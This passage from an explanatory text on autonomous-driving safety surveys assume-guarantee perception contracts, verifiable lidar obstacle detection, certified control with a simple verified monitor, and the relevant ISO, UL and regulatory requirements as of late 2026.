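| Păsăreanu and colleagues | The modelled aircraft stays on the taxiway if the monitor enforces the assumption. | How often the monitor stops the aircraft | A simplified model of taxiing |
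| Cleaveland and colleagues | The collision probability lies in the calculated range if the intervals are correct. | The intervals for the detection probability | Automatic braking in CARLA |
| Geng and colleagues | The car stays in the reachable set if errors stay within their bounds. | The error bounds, at 95% | A racing car and a hill-climbing car |
| Peper and colleagues | Every system inside the intervals reaches the minimum success rate. | The intervals and how well they fit a new environment | A moving agent and a hill-climbing car |
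| Miao and colleagues | The true state is among the candidates if the network conforms. | The candidates, learned from data | Cruise control in different weather |

### Moving the guarantee to a simpler component

If nobody can prove that the network meets its contract, engineers can base the guarantee on something easier to analyse. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) takes an existing lidar algorithm that finds obstacles by geometry, without a neural network, and derives strict limits on what it can detect. From these limits, engineers can work out which lidar they need to meet a given safety requirement.

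As a simplified example, suppose the lidar's beams are 0.4° apart vertically, so the gap between them at a distance of D metres is about 0.007 · D metres. To distinguish an upright object from the road, the algorithm needs two points, one above the other. At least two beams are certain to hit an object if it is at least twice as tall as the gap. A car 1.5 m tall meets this condition up to 107 m away, but a box 0.3 m tall meets it only up to 21 m.

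These distances can replace the 40 m range in the braking example. If the algorithm finds the box in the first frame after the box comes within range, the car needs 19 m to stop at 40 km/h and 26 m at 50 km/h. The car is therefore guaranteed to stop for the box at 40 km/h but not at 50. This calculation uses no training data, and it applies equally to kinds of object that nobody has labelled.

The guarantee holds only if the laser light returns to the sensor. Glass can let the light through, a dark surface can absorb most of it, and fog can scatter it. A taut chain 2 cm thick can fit between two laser beams at any distance beyond 3 m, so this lidar would give no guarantee for the chains that Waymo's vehicles hit. The algorithm also can't detect a pedestrian behind a parked van, read a traffic light or predict whether a cyclist will turn. It can run alongside a neural detector and make the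 car brake when the network misses a large obstacle, but it can't replace the network.

#### Controllers that must supply evidence

Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) divide the work differently in *Certified Control*. The main controller may use any software, including neural networks, but it has to submit a *certificate* with each action it proposes. A monitor checks the certificate and intervenes if the evidence is insufficient. Because checking a solution is often much easier than finding one, the monitor needs so little code that engineers can formally verify it.

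The certificate for the claim "the lane ahead is clear" is a selection of lidar points. The monitor checks that they come from the sensor, that they lie far enough ahead, and that the gaps between them are too small to hide an obstacle of a given size. The monitor needs only simple geometry, even if the controller needs complicated software to choose the points, for example to ignore reflections from snowflakes.

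An ordinary planner treats the space occupied by an undetected car as free road. Under certified control, the controller must show that the road is free, using laser points that a car in the lane would block. If the lidar works correctly, a network that misses the car therefore can't produce a valid certificate. The drawback is unnecessary braking, for instance on wet asphalt that reflects too little light back to the sensor.

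A certificate can establish only what the sensor data show at that moment. Points on an empty lane cannot show whether a child is about to run into it, and an object smaller than the permitted gaps can still go unnoticed. It is also hard to imagine a simple check for claims such as "this pedestrian will wait" or "this person is directing traffic", although drivers constantly depend on such judgements.

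### What standards and regulators ask for

Three standards deal with the evidence for learned components. They are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise without a fault, for example when a detector works as designed but misses a pedestrian in unusual clothing. It classifies scenarios as known or unknown, and as hazardous or harmless. Developers have to look for the conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour, improve the system or restrict its use, and test whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The remaining risk includes the risk from scenarios that nobody has identified yet, for which developers have to set a validation target, such as a number of test kilometres.

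ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) applies specifically to artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Under it, developers should derive safety requirements for the AI component from those of the vehicle, which is also the purpose of a perception contract. They have to show that their datasets are suitable, for example that the data represent the intended conditions and the labels are accurate enough. The document also calls for testing, a structured safety argument and monitoring after release.

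UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires a complete safety case for an autonomous product, consisting of claims, arguments and evidence. It also requires an independent assessment. It lists many topics that the safety case has to address, including machine learning and its training data, but it doesn't prescribe a technology or set a numerical pass mark. Manufacturers also have to define indicators that show during operation whether their claims still hold.

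None of the three requires formal proof, but a manufacturer can use one as evidence. An assume-guarantee argument fits well into a safety case, where a proof covers the controller and test results cover the detector. An assessor would then have to judge whether the test results are strong enough to support the assumption in the proof.

#### Binding rules in late 2026

The EU regulation on automated driving systems, which has applied since 2022, relies on an audit of the manufacturer's safety concept, on tests and on reports from vehicles in use. It gives one death in ten million hours of operation as an indication of acceptable risk, though manufacturers may justify a different measure. By the 3/n rule, confirming this figure by driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death, nearly three times as long as Waymo's vehicles had driven without a human driver by June 2026.

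The UN Regulation on driverless vehicles is still a draft. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and the government plans to implement it fully in 2027. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and NHTSA deals with defects once the vehicles are on the road. None of these rules requires a formal proof about the detector or the vehicle.
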